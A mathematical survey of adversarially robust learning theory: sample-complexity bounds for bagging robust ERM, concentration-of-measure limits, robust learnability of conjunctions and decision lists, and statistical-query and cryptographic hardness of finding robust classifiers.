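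The second step shows that this cannot happen if q is large. Record for each classifier the set of points z_i at which it is wrong. By Sauer's lemma, there are at most (eq/d)^d different sets when q ≥ d. One set with at least q/5 points must therefore come from at least 2^m / (16(eq/d)^d) subsets. But RERM is correct on every perturbation of every example it keeps, so a classifier that is wrong at z_i was trained without example i. All the subsets that produce this set of errors omit the same q/5 or more examples, and there are at most 2^(m−q/5) of those. Hence

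2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d.

The left-hand side grows exponentially in q and the right-hand side only polynomially. The inequality already fails at q = 60d, so q is at most 60d. For d = 1, counting the possible sets exactly lowers the limit from 60 to 48.

In a random sample, each example is equally likely to be the one left out, so a vote trained on m − 1 examples has expected robust error at most 60d/m. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a vote on the first t examples for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, then take a majority over these votes.

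They describe the result as showing that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, but this ignores constant factors. For d = 10 and an expected error of 5%, the bound 60d/m requires 12,000 examples. The corresponding bound for ordinary learning, d/m, comes from an older version of the one-inclusion graph and requires 200. The factor of 60 may come from the proof method. Like the earlier VC bounds, the 60d/m bound guarantees nothing for a network that can fit every labelling of its training images.

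The theorem's formula has no term that depends on the attacker. The uniform convergence bound has a factor of log k when each perturbation set contains k points, but the bagging bound has no such factor, even when the perturbation sets are infinite.

### When no classifier in the class is perfect

In the agnostic setting, a cut-off at one half is too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the score at each point, which is the share of the classifiers that output +. They average the scores over different initial parts of the first two thirds of the sample, and then choose the cut-off with the fewest robust errors on the last third. If R* is the lowest robust error in the class, the result satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

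robust error ≤ R* + C × ( √(R*(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m ).

The learner therefore needs at most on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/α² examples to come within α of R*, as in ordinary agnostic learning. It needs fewer when R* is small. Suppose m = 10,000, d + ln(1/δ) = 25 and C = 1. The bound then adds 0.0275 to R* if R* = 0.25, but only 0.0075 if R* = 0.01.

The proof again compares kept and omitted examples. On the kept examples, RERM makes no more robust errors than the best classifier for the whole sample. The difference between errors on omitted and kept examples is a correlation with random signs, which Rademacher complexity bounds by order √(dm).

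Montasser's agnostic bound is R* plus a term of order √((d ln² m + ln(1/δ))/m). This term has an extra logarithmic factor and, unlike the term in Hanneke and Shaeiri's bound, does not shrink when R* is small. His learner runs RERM once to find the largest part of the sample that some classifier labels without robust errors, then boosts the bagging learner on that part.

### How many runs of RERM are necessary?

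Running RERM on every subset is infeasible, since 100 examples already have about 10^30 subsets. A random selection gives nearly the same vote if it represents all the classifiers well at every point the attacker might choose, and on the order of d* runs are enough for this. Montasser uses on the order of d* + ln(1/δ) runs, each on a random sample drawn with repetition from an initial part of the training data. The dual VC dimension thus affects the computing time but no longer the number of examples. The 2019 learner needed on the order of m^d runs. Bagging can also do all its runs in parallel, whereas boosting must do its rounds in sequence.

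For halfspaces, d* is of the same order as d, but for some classes it is 2^(d+1) − 1, which is about two million for d = 20. Montasser proves that a learner with access to the class only through RERM may need d* runs of RERM. For every d and every sample size, there is a class with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any such learner that runs RERM fewer than d* times has robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3.

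The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows the idea. The class consists of many classifiers f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, each with a + point and a − point that it alone mislabels. Suppose two runs of RERM return f₁ and f₂, neither of which is the robust classifier. On both the + point that only f₁ mislabels and the − point that only f₂ mislabels, f₁ outputs − and f₂ outputs +. The learner therefore cannot tell the two points apart, and whatever it outputs there is wrong half the time. With a third classifier, the majority vote is always correct, because at most one of the three is wrong at any point.

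Ordinary learning has no such requirement. Montasser cites recent work showing that a majority vote of three ERM classifiers, trained on separate samples, achieves the optimal order.

Counting runs of RERM also leaves out the computation within each run, and finding the classifier with the fewest robust errors can be computationally hard. If RERM is efficient for a class and d* is moderate, bagging gives an efficient robust learner in the realisable setting. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would make them more robust on new data.

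### Staying in the class, or asking for less

Sometimes a member of the class can replace the majority vote. The projection number of a class is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of its classifiers, some member of the class agrees with their majority at every point where fewer than 1/k of them disagree with it. It is 2 for thresholds, because a majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold, and 3 for intervals, because a majority vote of intervals may consist of two separate pieces. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a class with projection number k has a proper robust learner that needs on the order of (dk ln k + ln(1/δ))/α examples. The class on which every proper learner fails has an infinite projection number, because it contains large collections of classifiers that almost all output + at any given point, while every member of the class outputs − somewhere.

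Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner introduced learning with tolerance, in which the attacker can move inputs by up to ε, but the learner only has to match the best robust error in the class at a larger radius, (1 + γ)ε. The best earlier bound for balls in n dimensions grew like d(ln d + n ln(1 + 1/γ)). For images with 3,072 pixel values and γ = 0.1, the factor multiplying d is about 7,400. Bagging removes that factor and needs no tolerance. Tolerance still allows simpler learners, including some that are almost proper, but some classes of VC dimension 1 have no fully proper robust learner even with tolerance.

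### A Gaussian problem in which robustness costs more

The Gaussian problem that Schmidt and colleagues described in 2018 seems to contradict these results. Ordinary learning needs only a constant number of examples in this problem, but Montasser and colleagues state that robust learning needs at least on the order of √n/ln n.

A numerical example shows where the difference comes from. The + class is centred at an unknown vector of n = 10,000 entries, each 1 or −1, and the − class is centred at the opposite point. Every coordinate has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 5, and the attacker can change every coordinate by up to 0.5. The learner reverses the sign of the inputs labelled −, averages all m inputs, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

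| Training examples | Average size of a weight | Typical weighted sum | Reduction by the attacker | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | below 0.01% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 10,000 | 7,500 | below 0.01% | below 1% |

With one example, the weights are mostly noise. This hardly affects the ordinary error, because random errors in 10,000 weights largely cancel. But the attacker can move each coordinate against the sign of its weight, so every error in the weights adds to the attack. The number of examples needed to average out the noise grows like σ². One example is enough for ordinary learning as long as σ is at most of order n^(1/4), so robust learning can need order √n examples where ordinary learning needs one. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues shows that no other learner can do much better than averaging.

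The two results are compatible because the bagging theorem is about the worst distribution. Linear classifiers through the origin have VC dimension n, so the worst distribution requires on the order of n/α examples, with or without an attacker. The Gaussian problem requires far fewer, 1 without an attacker and about √n with one. In other problems, requiring robustness lowers the number of examples, for example when the attacker can replace any input with any other.

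A guarantee that holds for every distribution therefore does not predict how much more data is needed to learn a robust classifier for a particular collection of images. It also bounds only the gap between the learner's robust error and the lowest robust error in the class, and that lowest error may be high.

### Smooth label probabilities instead of a fixed class

Nonparametric theory allows any classifier and assumes that the probability η(x) that an input x has label + varies smoothly with x. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) determines how fast the robust error can fall under this assumption. The paper measures the excess over the ordinary Bayes error, so the excess includes the errors that an attacker forces on every classifier.

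They first show that this excess is at most the sum of the classifier's ordinary excess error and its boundary volume, and at least half that sum. The boundary volume is the probability that a random input lies within distance ε of a point that the classifier labels differently. A robust classifier therefore needs to be accurate and to have few inputs near its decision boundary.

Let β be the smoothness of η, where β = 1 means that η changes by at most a constant times the distance. Let τ describe how rare near-ties are: the probability that η is within t of 1/2 is at most of order t^τ. For inputs spread over a cube in n dimensions and τβ < 1, the best excess that a learner can guarantee for all such distributions is of order

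m^(−β(1+τ)/(2β+n)) + ε^(β(1+τ)/(β+1)).

If τβ > 1, the second term is ε. If η is smoother in some directions than in others, the first term depends on an average of the smoothness over all directions, but the second depends only on the smoothness in the least smooth direction.

The second term does not depend on m, because it remains even for a learner that knows the distribution exactly. With β = 1, τ = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, it is about 0.03, ignoring constants. In one dimension, the first term falls to that level at 1,000 examples, and more data cannot improve the order of the total. In ten dimensions, the first term reaches that level only at 10^12 examples.

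The size of the second term comes from a tradeoff between robustness and ordinary accuracy. Suppose that η crosses 1/2 and returns within an interval of width h. Placing a decision boundary there exposes about a fraction ε of the inputs to attack, while leaving it out causes ordinary errors of order h^(β+1). Leaving it out is therefore better when h is below about ε^(1/(β+1)). For β = 1 and ε = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1, so the best robust classifier smooths over details up to about ten times as wide as the attacker's reach.

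Zhang and colleagues turn this into a method that fits local polynomials and chooses the amount of smoothing by the robust error on held-out data. On 569 breast cancer cases with three features, its test error averaged 6.4% over a range of attack sizes, compared with 6.8% for an adversarially trained network and 8.9% for the better of two nearest-neighbour methods. The lead over the network is small, and a test on three features gives little evidence of how the method would perform on images.

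A classifier that follows every crossing is more accurate without an attacker, so ordinary accuracy and robustness can conflict. For n = 1, β = 1, τ = 1/2 and ε = m^(−1/2), the best robust excess is of order m^(−3/8). If the learner must also achieve the best possible order of ordinary error, the best robust excess is of order m^(−1/3). This is larger by a factor of m^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 for a million examples.

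## What if a small perturbation can change the true label?

The guarantees for bagging and the other learners treat the original label as correct throughout the perturbation set. This makes little sense for inputs near a true boundary between classes. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits, and the true label is 1 when more than half the bits are 1. An attacker who can flip 50 bits can change the true label of 68% of inputs, so by this measure a classifier that is right on every string has a robust error of 68%.

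Error-region risk avoids this problem by comparing each prediction with the true label of the perturbed point. A perfect classifier then has risk 0 however far the attacker can move an input, so overlap between the classes' perturbation sets no longer forces any errors. The attacker can succeed only by moving an input into the error region E, the set of points that the classifier gets wrong. The risk is the probability that a random input lies within the attacker's reach of E.

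### Why most inputs lie near the error region

In many high-dimensional spaces, most points lie close to any set of non-negligible probability, a phenomenon known as concentration of measure. For example, 98% of random 10,000-bit strings have between 4,884 and 5,116 ones. Any quantity that changes by at most 1 when a single bit changes is similarly predictable. By McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that it is b or more below its average is at most e^(−2b²/n), where n is the number of bits, and the same bound holds for b or more above.

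Let f(x) be the number of flips needed to get from x to E. One flip changes f by at most 1, so the inequality applies. Suppose n = 10,000 and the classifier's ordinary error is 1%.

1. Let a be the average of f. On E itself f is 0, which is a below the average, so 0.01 ≤ e^(−2a²/n). Hence a is at most √(n ln(100)/2), or about 152.
2. The probability that f is √(n ln(2)/2) or more above its average is at most 1/2. This margin is about 59.

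At least half of all inputs therefore lie within 152 + 59 = 211 flips of the error region, or 2.1% of the bits. The same calculation gives 304 flips for 99% of inputs, and the only property of the classifier it uses is the error rate. The number of flips grows like √n, so the share of bits shrinks as strings get longer. For half of all inputs, it falls to about 0.2% at a million bits.

Diochnos and colleagues obtained smaller numbers in 2018 from an isoperimetric inequality, which identifies the sets of a given size that grow least when every point within a given distance is added. For uniform bit strings, these sets are balls, such as all strings with at most k ones. About 1% of 10,000-bit strings have at most 4,884 ones and half have at most 5,000, so about 116 flips are enough to get from half of all strings to any error region that contains 1% of them. No bound based on the error rate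 alone can be lower, because a classifier could be wrong on exactly the strings with at most 4,884 ones.

| Ordinary error, n = 10,000 | Flips from McDiarmid's inequality | Flips from the isoperimetric inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 211 | 116 |
| 0.01% | 274 | 186 |
| 0.0001% | 322 | 238 |

Each number of flips listed is enough to move at least half of all inputs into the error region. Reducing the classifier's error rate by a factor of 10,000 only about doubles the number in the last column.

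Random flips are much less dangerous than adversarial ones. If the error region consists of the strings with at most 4,884 ones, flipping 211 randomly chosen bits typically changes the number of ones by about 15, while an attacker who flips only ones to zeros lowers it by 211.

### Other concentrated spaces

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extends the argument to any space with concentration. It defines α(b) as the largest possible probability that a random input lies more than b from a set of probability at least 1/2. If a classifier's ordinary error exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within b of its error region.

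To see why, suppose that at least half of all inputs were more than b away from E. Then all but at most α(b) of the probability would lie within b of these inputs. Since E has probability greater than α(b), some point of E would lie within b of one of them, which contradicts the assumption. So more than half of all inputs lie within b of E. If the attacker can move inputs a further distance b₂, at most α(b₂) of the probability remains out of reach.

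In many standard spaces, α(b) is at most k₁e^(−k₂b²/n) for constants k₁ and k₂, with distances scaled so that a typical input has length about n. Examples are Gaussian inputs, uniform inputs on a sphere or in a cube, and lists of n independent features where the attacker can replace some of the features. In all these spaces, perturbations of order √n can move most inputs into the error region if the ordinary error is a fixed positive number. The derivation of the 211 flips used only the independence of the bits, so it holds for any 10,000 independent features.

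Among sets with the same probability under a Gaussian distribution, half-spaces gain the least probability when expanded by a fixed distance. If the input coordinates are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a classifier errs on 1% of inputs, then at least half of all inputs lie within a Euclidean distance of 2.33 of an error, in any number of dimensions. That distance is small compared with the length of a typical input, which is 55 in 3,072 dimensions.

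These theorems prove only that a misclassified point exists nearby. For independent features, *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) gives an attack that finds one in polynomial time. The theorems do not cover photographs, because their pixels are far from independent, so researchers have to measure whether images concentrate in the same way.

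### More data lowers the error too slowly

A perfect classifier has zero error-region risk, so a learner could in principle avoid the attack by collecting enough data to make its ordinary error tiny. *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) shows how much data this can take.

Suppose two possible true labelling functions, c₁ and c₂, disagree on between 1/(200m) and 1/(100m) of inputs. With probability at least 99%, a sample of m examples contains none of these inputs, so the learner cannot tell which function is correct. Any classifier is wrong under one of them wherever they disagree. So for at least one of them, the learner's ordinary error is at least 1/(400m) with probability at least 49%. By concentration of measure, most inputs are then close to one of these errors.

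For uniform strings of 10,000 bits and a million examples, the calculation above shows that 374 flips take at least half of all inputs into the error region. With a million times as many examples, 469 flips are enough.

In general, a learner that can resist b flips needs at least 2^(order b²/n) examples. The theorem applies when the input space is concentrated and the class contains pairs of classifiers that disagree with very small probability, as with half-spaces on Gaussian inputs or monotone conjunctions on uniform bit strings.

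| What the learner must resist | Lower bound on the number of examples |
|---|---|
| order √n flips | a constant, so no useful limit |
| √n × (log n)² flips | more than any power of n |
| n^0.9 flips | 2^(order n^0.8) |
| every budget that grows more slowly than n | 2^(order n) |

The bagging theorem does not contradict these bounds, because it measures error against the original label and guarantees only a robust error close to the best in the class.

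Diochnos and colleagues also consider an attacker who can first delete a small share of the training examples, such as 1/n^10. This attacker can delete every example on which c₁ and c₂ disagree, so the learner cannot tell them apart however large the sample is. Some classes that are learnable without an attacker therefore become unlearnable.

### No useful class is learnable under every distribution

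A single bit flip, rather than order √n flips, can be enough to make learning difficult, as Gourdeau and colleagues showed with an example in 2019. The true label is either the first bit or the second, and the distribution produces only strings in which these two bits are equal. Both rules fit every example, so a learner that picks either one has zero error on unperturbed strings. But flipping one of the two bits produces a string on which the rules disagree, so whatever the learner outputs has error-region risk at least 1/2 under one of them. More data doesn't help, because the two bits are equal in every example.

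The last step relies on an inequality that the later proofs also use. If the attacker can move an input to a point where c₁ and c₂ disagree, then any classifier h is wrong there under one of them. Hence

risk of h when c₁ is true + risk of h when c₂ is true ≥ probability that the attacker can reach a disagreement.

Gourdeau and colleagues generalise the example to every non-trivial class. A class is trivial if, for each string length, it contains at most two functions, which differ on every string, so that one example identifies the true function. For any other class, they find two functions that agree at some string but disagree after one bit is flipped. They then concentrate the distribution so strongly around that string that a sample of polynomial size almost never distinguishes the functions. So no non-trivial class is robustly learnable from polynomially many random examples under every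 distribution, even if the adversary can flip only one bit.

### Monotone conjunctions and the log n threshold

Gourdeau and colleagues restrict the distribution to be log-Lipschitz, which means that flipping one bit changes the probability of a string by at most a constant factor. The uniform distribution satisfies this condition, as does any distribution with independent bits whose probabilities of being 1 stay away from 0 and 1. Every string then has positive probability, but the number of flips that a learner can resist is still limited.

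The limit appears even for monotone conjunctions and uniform strings. Take two conjunctions of 20 bits each with no bit in common. A random string satisfies each one with probability about one in a million, so 7,232 examples all have label 0 under both with probability about 98.6%. An attacker who can flip 10 bits of a string can make it satisfy the second conjunction whenever at least 10 of that conjunction's bits are already 1, which happens with probability 59%. The first conjunction almost always still outputs 0 on the changed string, so the two disagree there. Examples that all have label 0 don't distinguish the two conjunctions, so the learner's output then has error-region risk at least 29% for one of them.

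With ρ flips, the same argument works for conjunctions of 2ρ bits, if the strings have at least 4ρ bits. Even with 4^(ρ−1) examples, the learner's average risk is at least 1/8 for one of the two conjunctions. Each extra flip multiplies this number of examples by four, so 11 flips keep the risk that high even with a million examples. This is far fewer than the 374 flips from the general concentration argument. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) proves that the number of examples must grow exponentially with the number of flips for monotone conjunctions and every class that contains them. If the number of flips grows faster than log n, no polynomial number of examples is enough for the learner.

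When the attacker can flip only order log n bits, the standard algorithm for conjunctions, which drops every bit that equals 0 in a positive example, succeeds under any log-Lipschitz distribution. The proof of the 2019 theorem has two cases:

- If the true conjunction is short, positive examples are common enough for the algorithm to find it exactly, and the risk is 0.
- If it is long, the algorithm may keep too many bits. But it never drops a correct bit, so it errs only on strings that satisfy the true conjunction. A typical string is too many flips away from these for the attacker to reach them.

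For uniform strings of n bits, a learner needs at most 2^(l+1) ln(n/δ) examples to find a conjunction of l bits exactly with probability 1 − δ. The table applies this bound to strings of 10,000 bits, for a risk of at most 1% and δ = 0.05.

| Flips | Length from which the second case applies | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1,600 |
| 1 | 11 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 22 | 51 million |
| 10 | 35 | 420 billion |

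The numbers remain polynomial in n as long as the number of flips is of order log n, but they quickly become impractical. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) also points out that, in the second case, a learner can be robust without identifying the truth exactly.

Parities label a string by whether certain of its bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. They do not have this threshold, because the true parity is easy to find from uniformly random strings. Each wrong parity agrees with a random example only half the time, so 105 examples are enough to identify the true one among the 2^100 parities on 100 bits with probability at least 96%. The learner then makes no errors, however many bits are flipped. Conjunctions are harder because two different conjunctions can agree on almost every input.

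### Decision lists

A decision list applies a series of tests in order and returns the output attached to the first test that holds. In a k-decision list, each test is a conjunction of at most k conditions, such as "bit 3 is 1" or "bit 8 is 0". Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for every fixed k, polynomially many examples are enough to learn these lists robustly under log-Lipschitz distributions when an adversary can flip up to log n of the n input bits.

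Their learner is an ordinary one, run until its error is polynomially small in n. The proof has to show that log n flips cannot turn such a small error region into a large one. The region where two lists disagree is a union of simpler sets, each defined by a list of clauses that must all hold. A clause holds if at least one of its conditions does, and it has at most k conditions. There are two possibilities for each set:

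- Many of its clauses have no bits in common. A typical input then violates many of them, and each flip can repair only one.
- Only a few clauses have no bits in common. The proof fixes the values of all the bits in a largest such group. Every other clause contains at least one of these bits, so it becomes shorter, and the argument can start again with k − 1 in place of k.

Some learners need only polynomially many examples when there is no attacker. Gourdeau and colleagues ask whether running every such learner to a small enough error also makes it robust to log n bit flips under the uniform distribution. Results for all the classes studied by 2022 suggested that it does.

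### Asking for labels

Random examples do not provide labels for the perturbed points an attacker might choose, but a learner can sometimes ask for those labels. A membership query returns the true label of any n-bit string the learner picks, and the learner can identify a monotone conjunction exactly with n such queries. It starts from the string of all ones, which always has label 1, and for each bit queries the same string with only that bit set to 0. The label changes exactly when that bit belongs to the conjunction.

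Such strings may look nothing like real inputs. Local membership queries, which Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade studied in 2013, allow only strings near a training example. If the allowed distance is small, these queries may reveal very little. Suppose the target is one of two conjunctions of 40 bits each, with no bit in common, and the learner has 1,000 uniformly random examples. The probability that at least one example is within five flips of satisfying either conjunction is about 0.14%. If none is, every query within five flips of an example returns 0 under both conjunctions, so the learner can't tell them apart, and an attacker with 20 flips can exploit that uncertainty.

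A more powerful kind of query tests a whole perturbation set. The learner submits a classifier and a training example, and receives either a point in the example's perturbation set where the classifier is wrong or confirmation that no such point exists. For monotone conjunctions, the learner can start with the conjunction of all n bits and drop every bit that equals 0 in a returned point. Each returned point removes at least one wrong bit and no correct ones, so the learner receives at most n such points.

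The final conjunction is correct on every allowed perturbation of every training example, so the calculation for ordinary learning applies with error-region risk in place of ordinary error. For 100 bits, 7,232 examples are enough to ensure an error-region risk of at most 1% with probability at least 95%, under every distribution and for any number of flips.

Such a guarantee requires queries with a radius at least as large as the attacker's. Suppose that every input is the all-zero string and that the true label is the conjunction of either the first ρ bits or the next ρ bits. Both conjunctions output 0 on every string within ρ − 1 flips of the input, so queries of that radius cannot distinguish them, but an attacker with ρ flips can make either one output 1. Answering a query of the full radius requires knowing the true label of every point in the perturbation set, which is rarely possible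 for real data.

### Is it fair to count ordinary mistakes?

One objection to error-region risk is that it penalises a classifier for ordinary mistakes near an input that it classifies correctly. The attacker may have changed the input so that it truly belongs to another class, and the classifier might have made the same mistake without an attacker.

Diochnos and colleagues describe a stricter definition by Suggala and colleagues that partly addresses this. An attack counts only if the output differs from both the original label and the true label of the perturbed point. The definition then subtracts the ordinary error from the result. With two labels, an attack can count only if the perturbation leaves the true label unchanged.

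Concentration can still be a problem under the stricter definition. Suppose a classifier of 10,000-bit strings has an error rate of 1%, split equally between true 0s and true 1s. By McDiarmid's inequality, 99% of all inputs lie within 315 bit flips of a misclassified true 0, and 99% lie within 315 flips of a misclassified true 1. At least 98% of inputs are therefore within 315 flips of a misclassified input with the same true label. Subtracting the 1% that are already misclassified leaves at least 97% that are classified correctly but vulnerable to attack. If all the errors are on true 1s, however, no true 0 can be changed into an error without changing its true label, so the stricter risk can be much lower.

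Diochnos and colleagues defend error-region risk on the grounds that it guarantees that the classifier is wrong at the perturbed point. They regard the other definitions, under which even a perfect classifier can have a high risk, as possible approximations when the true label of the perturbed point is unknown.

This reply justifies calling the attacked predictions errors, but it doesn't show that it is reasonable to require a classifier to be correct throughout a perturbation set. If inputs are uniformly random strings of 10,000 bits, a classifier can keep half of them more than 211 bit flips from any error only if its ordinary error rate is below about 0.001%. Gourdeau and colleagues, who also prefer the error-region definition, concede that it may be too much to require a classifier to be correct in an entire ball around an input.

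## Can a robust classifier exist and still be infeasible to find?

Bounds on sample size, such as those of Hanneke and Shaeiri, place no limit on the learner's computation time. A few hundred examples can identify the right classifier among 2^100 candidates, but no computer could test every candidate. Some tasks have a much faster search method, but researchers have constructed others that probably have none.

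### Algorithms that see only averages

A proof that no efficient algorithm can learn some efficiently computable classifier would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open problem. Researchers therefore either assume that some other problem is hard or prove a limit for a restricted kind of algorithm. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues proved such a limit in the statistical query (SQ) model, which Kearns introduced.

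An SQ algorithm chooses a function of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives the function's average over the data distribution, with an error of up to τ in either direction. It never sees individual examples. A learner with about T/τ² examples can answer T such queries itself. Gradient descent fits the model because each coordinate of the gradient is an average over examples. *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes the model as covering most of the usual techniques, including gradient descent and methods that estimate moments. A variant in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) matches the permitted error to the sampling error of t examples. With t = 10,000, the permitted error is 0.005 for an event of probability 0.5 and 0.001 for an event of probability 0.01.

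Parities show how an SQ lower bound works and why it doesn't rule out every efficient algorithm. There are 2^100 parities on 100 uniformly random bits. Any query's squared correlations with these parities sum to at most 1, so if τ = 0.001, at most a million parities can shift the average by more than τ. For the rest, the average under random labels is an acceptable answer. Each query therefore rules out at most a million parities, and finding the true one takes about 10^24 queries. Yet with about 105 noise-free examples, Gaussian elimination finds it almost instantly, because each example is a linear equation in 100 unknown bits.

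An SQ lower bound is therefore evidence of hardness but not proof. Bubeck and colleagues argue that the evidence is strong. Every problem they knew of that had both an exponential SQ lower bound and a polynomial-time algorithm involved linear equations over finite fields, as parities do. Gaussian elimination fails with even a little label noise, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for noisy parities.

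### Two classes that differ only in hidden directions

Bubeck and colleagues start from two distributions on the line, A and B, whose low moments (averages of powers) match those of a standard Gaussian. In the smallest version, A takes the values −1 and 1 with probability 1/2 each. B takes the value 0 with probability 2/3, and −√3 and √3 with probability 1/6 each.

| Average of | A | B | Standard Gaussian |
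|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| t³ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t⁴ | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| t⁶ | 1 | 9 | 15 |

Inputs have 100 dimensions, and u is a randomly chosen direction. The component of an input along u follows A in one class and B in the other. In every direction perpendicular to u, both classes are standard Gaussian. Anyone who knows u can classify an input by checking whether its component along u is closer to a value of A or to a value of B. The closest values of A and B, 1 and √3, are 0.73 apart, so this classifier makes no robust errors at a Euclidean radius of 0.36.

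The classes are hard to tell apart without knowing u. A random direction v typically has a component of only about 0.1 along u, and the fourth moment along such a v is 2.9998 for one class and 3 for the other.

This small version is still fairly easy, because an algorithm can recover u by estimating all of the roughly 4.4 million fourth moments in 100 dimensions. Distributions with more values are much harder to tell apart. If A has 10 values and B has 11, at the zeros of two successive Hermite polynomials, their first 19 moments can match those of the Gaussian. There are about 10^22 twentieth moments in 100 dimensions, and along a typical v any difference in the twentieth moment shrinks by a factor of 10^20. But the closest values of A and B are still 0.33 apart. This gap shrinks only like 1/√M as the number M of matching moments grows, while the number of moments to check grows exponentially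 with M until M is comparable to the dimension.

Bubeck and colleagues also add a little Gaussian noise along u, because their proof requires smooth densities. The noise blocks an algebraic shortcut as well. If A took exactly the values −1 and 1, every input x in that class would satisfy (u·x)² = 1. This equation is linear in the 5,050 products of pairs of coordinates of u, so 5,050 inputs would be enough to find them. An SQ lower bound would not rule out that method. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* reports that newer SQ bounds need only matching moments, not this kind of smoothness, but appear to be weaker for some finer questions.

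The full construction uses k hidden directions instead of one, so that it tolerates larger perturbations. The distance between the classes then grows like √k, because their differences in the k components add up. However, k cannot be much larger than M, or the task becomes too easy for the hardness proof to work. In n dimensions, the perturbation radius can therefore reach almost √(ln n), whereas a typical input has length about √n.

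The last step adds one coordinate, which is 0 in one class and a small number ρ in the other. It reveals the label, but an attacker who can move inputs by more than ρ can erase it. The resulting task has three properties:

- Some classifier has robust error close to zero, and on the order of n examples are enough to identify one. The construction uses at most 2^(order n) sets of hidden directions, so this follows from the bound for RERM over a finite list.
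- A linear classifier that looks only at the extra coordinate makes no ordinary errors, and logistic regression can learn one efficiently.
- Every SQ algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a robust classifier, even one only slightly better than chance.

The lower bound holds even when the oracle's answers are so accurate that estimating them equally well from data would take exponentially many examples. The proof uses a counting argument, like the one for parities. Two random sets of hidden directions are nearly perpendicular, so a query that detects one set reveals almost nothing about the others. For all but a tiny share of the possible sets, the oracle can therefore answer a given query as if both classes were Gaussian noise.

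Nearest-neighbour classifiers are not SQ algorithms, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Bubeck and colleagues expect them to fail too, because the distances from a new input to the examples have nearly the same distribution for every class.

### Labels hidden by cryptography

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces the restriction on the algorithm with an assumption from cryptography. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random string.

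Suppose a pseudorandom generator turns 500 random bits into 1,000. One class consists of its outputs and the other of uniformly random 1,000-bit strings. There are at most 2^500 outputs, and each has fewer than 2^469 strings within 100 flips, so fewer than one in a billion of the 2^1,000 strings lie within 100 flips of any output. A classifier that labels a string "generated" if it is within 50 flips of an output, and "random" otherwise, is therefore almost perfectly robust to 50 flips. But no efficient algorithm can tell the two classes apart much better than chance, even when no bits are flipped, so none can compute this classifier.

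In this case, a robust classifier exists, and the learner may even have a full description of it, but evaluating it takes too long. The four explanations of fragility that Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn had listed earlier that year do not include this case. The later paper therefore proposes replacing "no robust classifier exists" with "no efficiently computable robust classifier exists".

Bubeck and colleagues make the robust classifier efficient but hard to find by using a generator with a trapdoor, a secret key that makes its outputs easy to recognise. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator works with remainders after division by N = pq, where p and q are large secret primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. It starts from a square, repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a square, and outputs 1 for each odd root and 0 for each even one. For N = 7 × 11 = 77, starting from 4 gives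 the roots 9, 25, 16 and 4, so the output is 1, 1, 0, 0. The first root is 9 because 9² = 81 leaves remainder 4, and the second is 25 because 25² = 625 leaves remainder 9.

Each string in the "generated" class contains the seed followed by the output. Anyone who knows p and q, the factors of N, can recompute the output from the seed and compare. For anyone else, the string looks random under the quadratic residuosity assumption, which is roughly that squares are hard to recognise without those factors. The key is short, so in principle a number of examples proportional to its length is enough to identify it. As before, an extra bit that reveals the label makes ordinary learning easy.

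In this version, if the attacker flips bits of the seed, someone with the key recomputes the wrong output. Trying every possible correction is feasible for two flips in 1,000 bits, which allow about 500,000 candidates, but not for ten, which allow more than 10^23. In the 2019 conference version of their paper, Bubeck and colleagues credit Degwekar and Vaikuntanathan with finding both the problem and the repair, which is to encode the whole string with an error-correcting code.

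### Hard to compute, or only hard to learn

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, build both kinds of task the same way. They start with a function g that maps n bits to one. To generate an example, they draw a random x, append g(x) in one class and the opposite bit in the other, and encode the result with an error-correcting code. They then put the label in front of the codeword as a separate bit.

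A classifier that reads only the first bit has perfect ordinary accuracy, but an attacker can set that bit to 0 in every input. A robust classifier then has to decode the rest of the input and compare the stored bit with g(x), so robust classification is only as feasible as computing g.

If g is a random function, no efficient robust classifier exists. There are 2^(2^100) functions on 100 bits and only about 2^(10^12) programs of up to a trillion bits, so for almost every function, no program that short can predict its output even slightly better than chance. This argument requires no unproven assumption. But the task is so hard that nobody could efficiently generate examples of it either, unless g has extra structure.

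If g is instead a pseudorandom function with a secret key, an efficient classifier that uses the key is robust to flips in one-eighth of the bits. Without the key, no efficient learner can tell g from a random function, so none does noticeably better than chance after the attack. Pseudorandom functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography already assumes there are.

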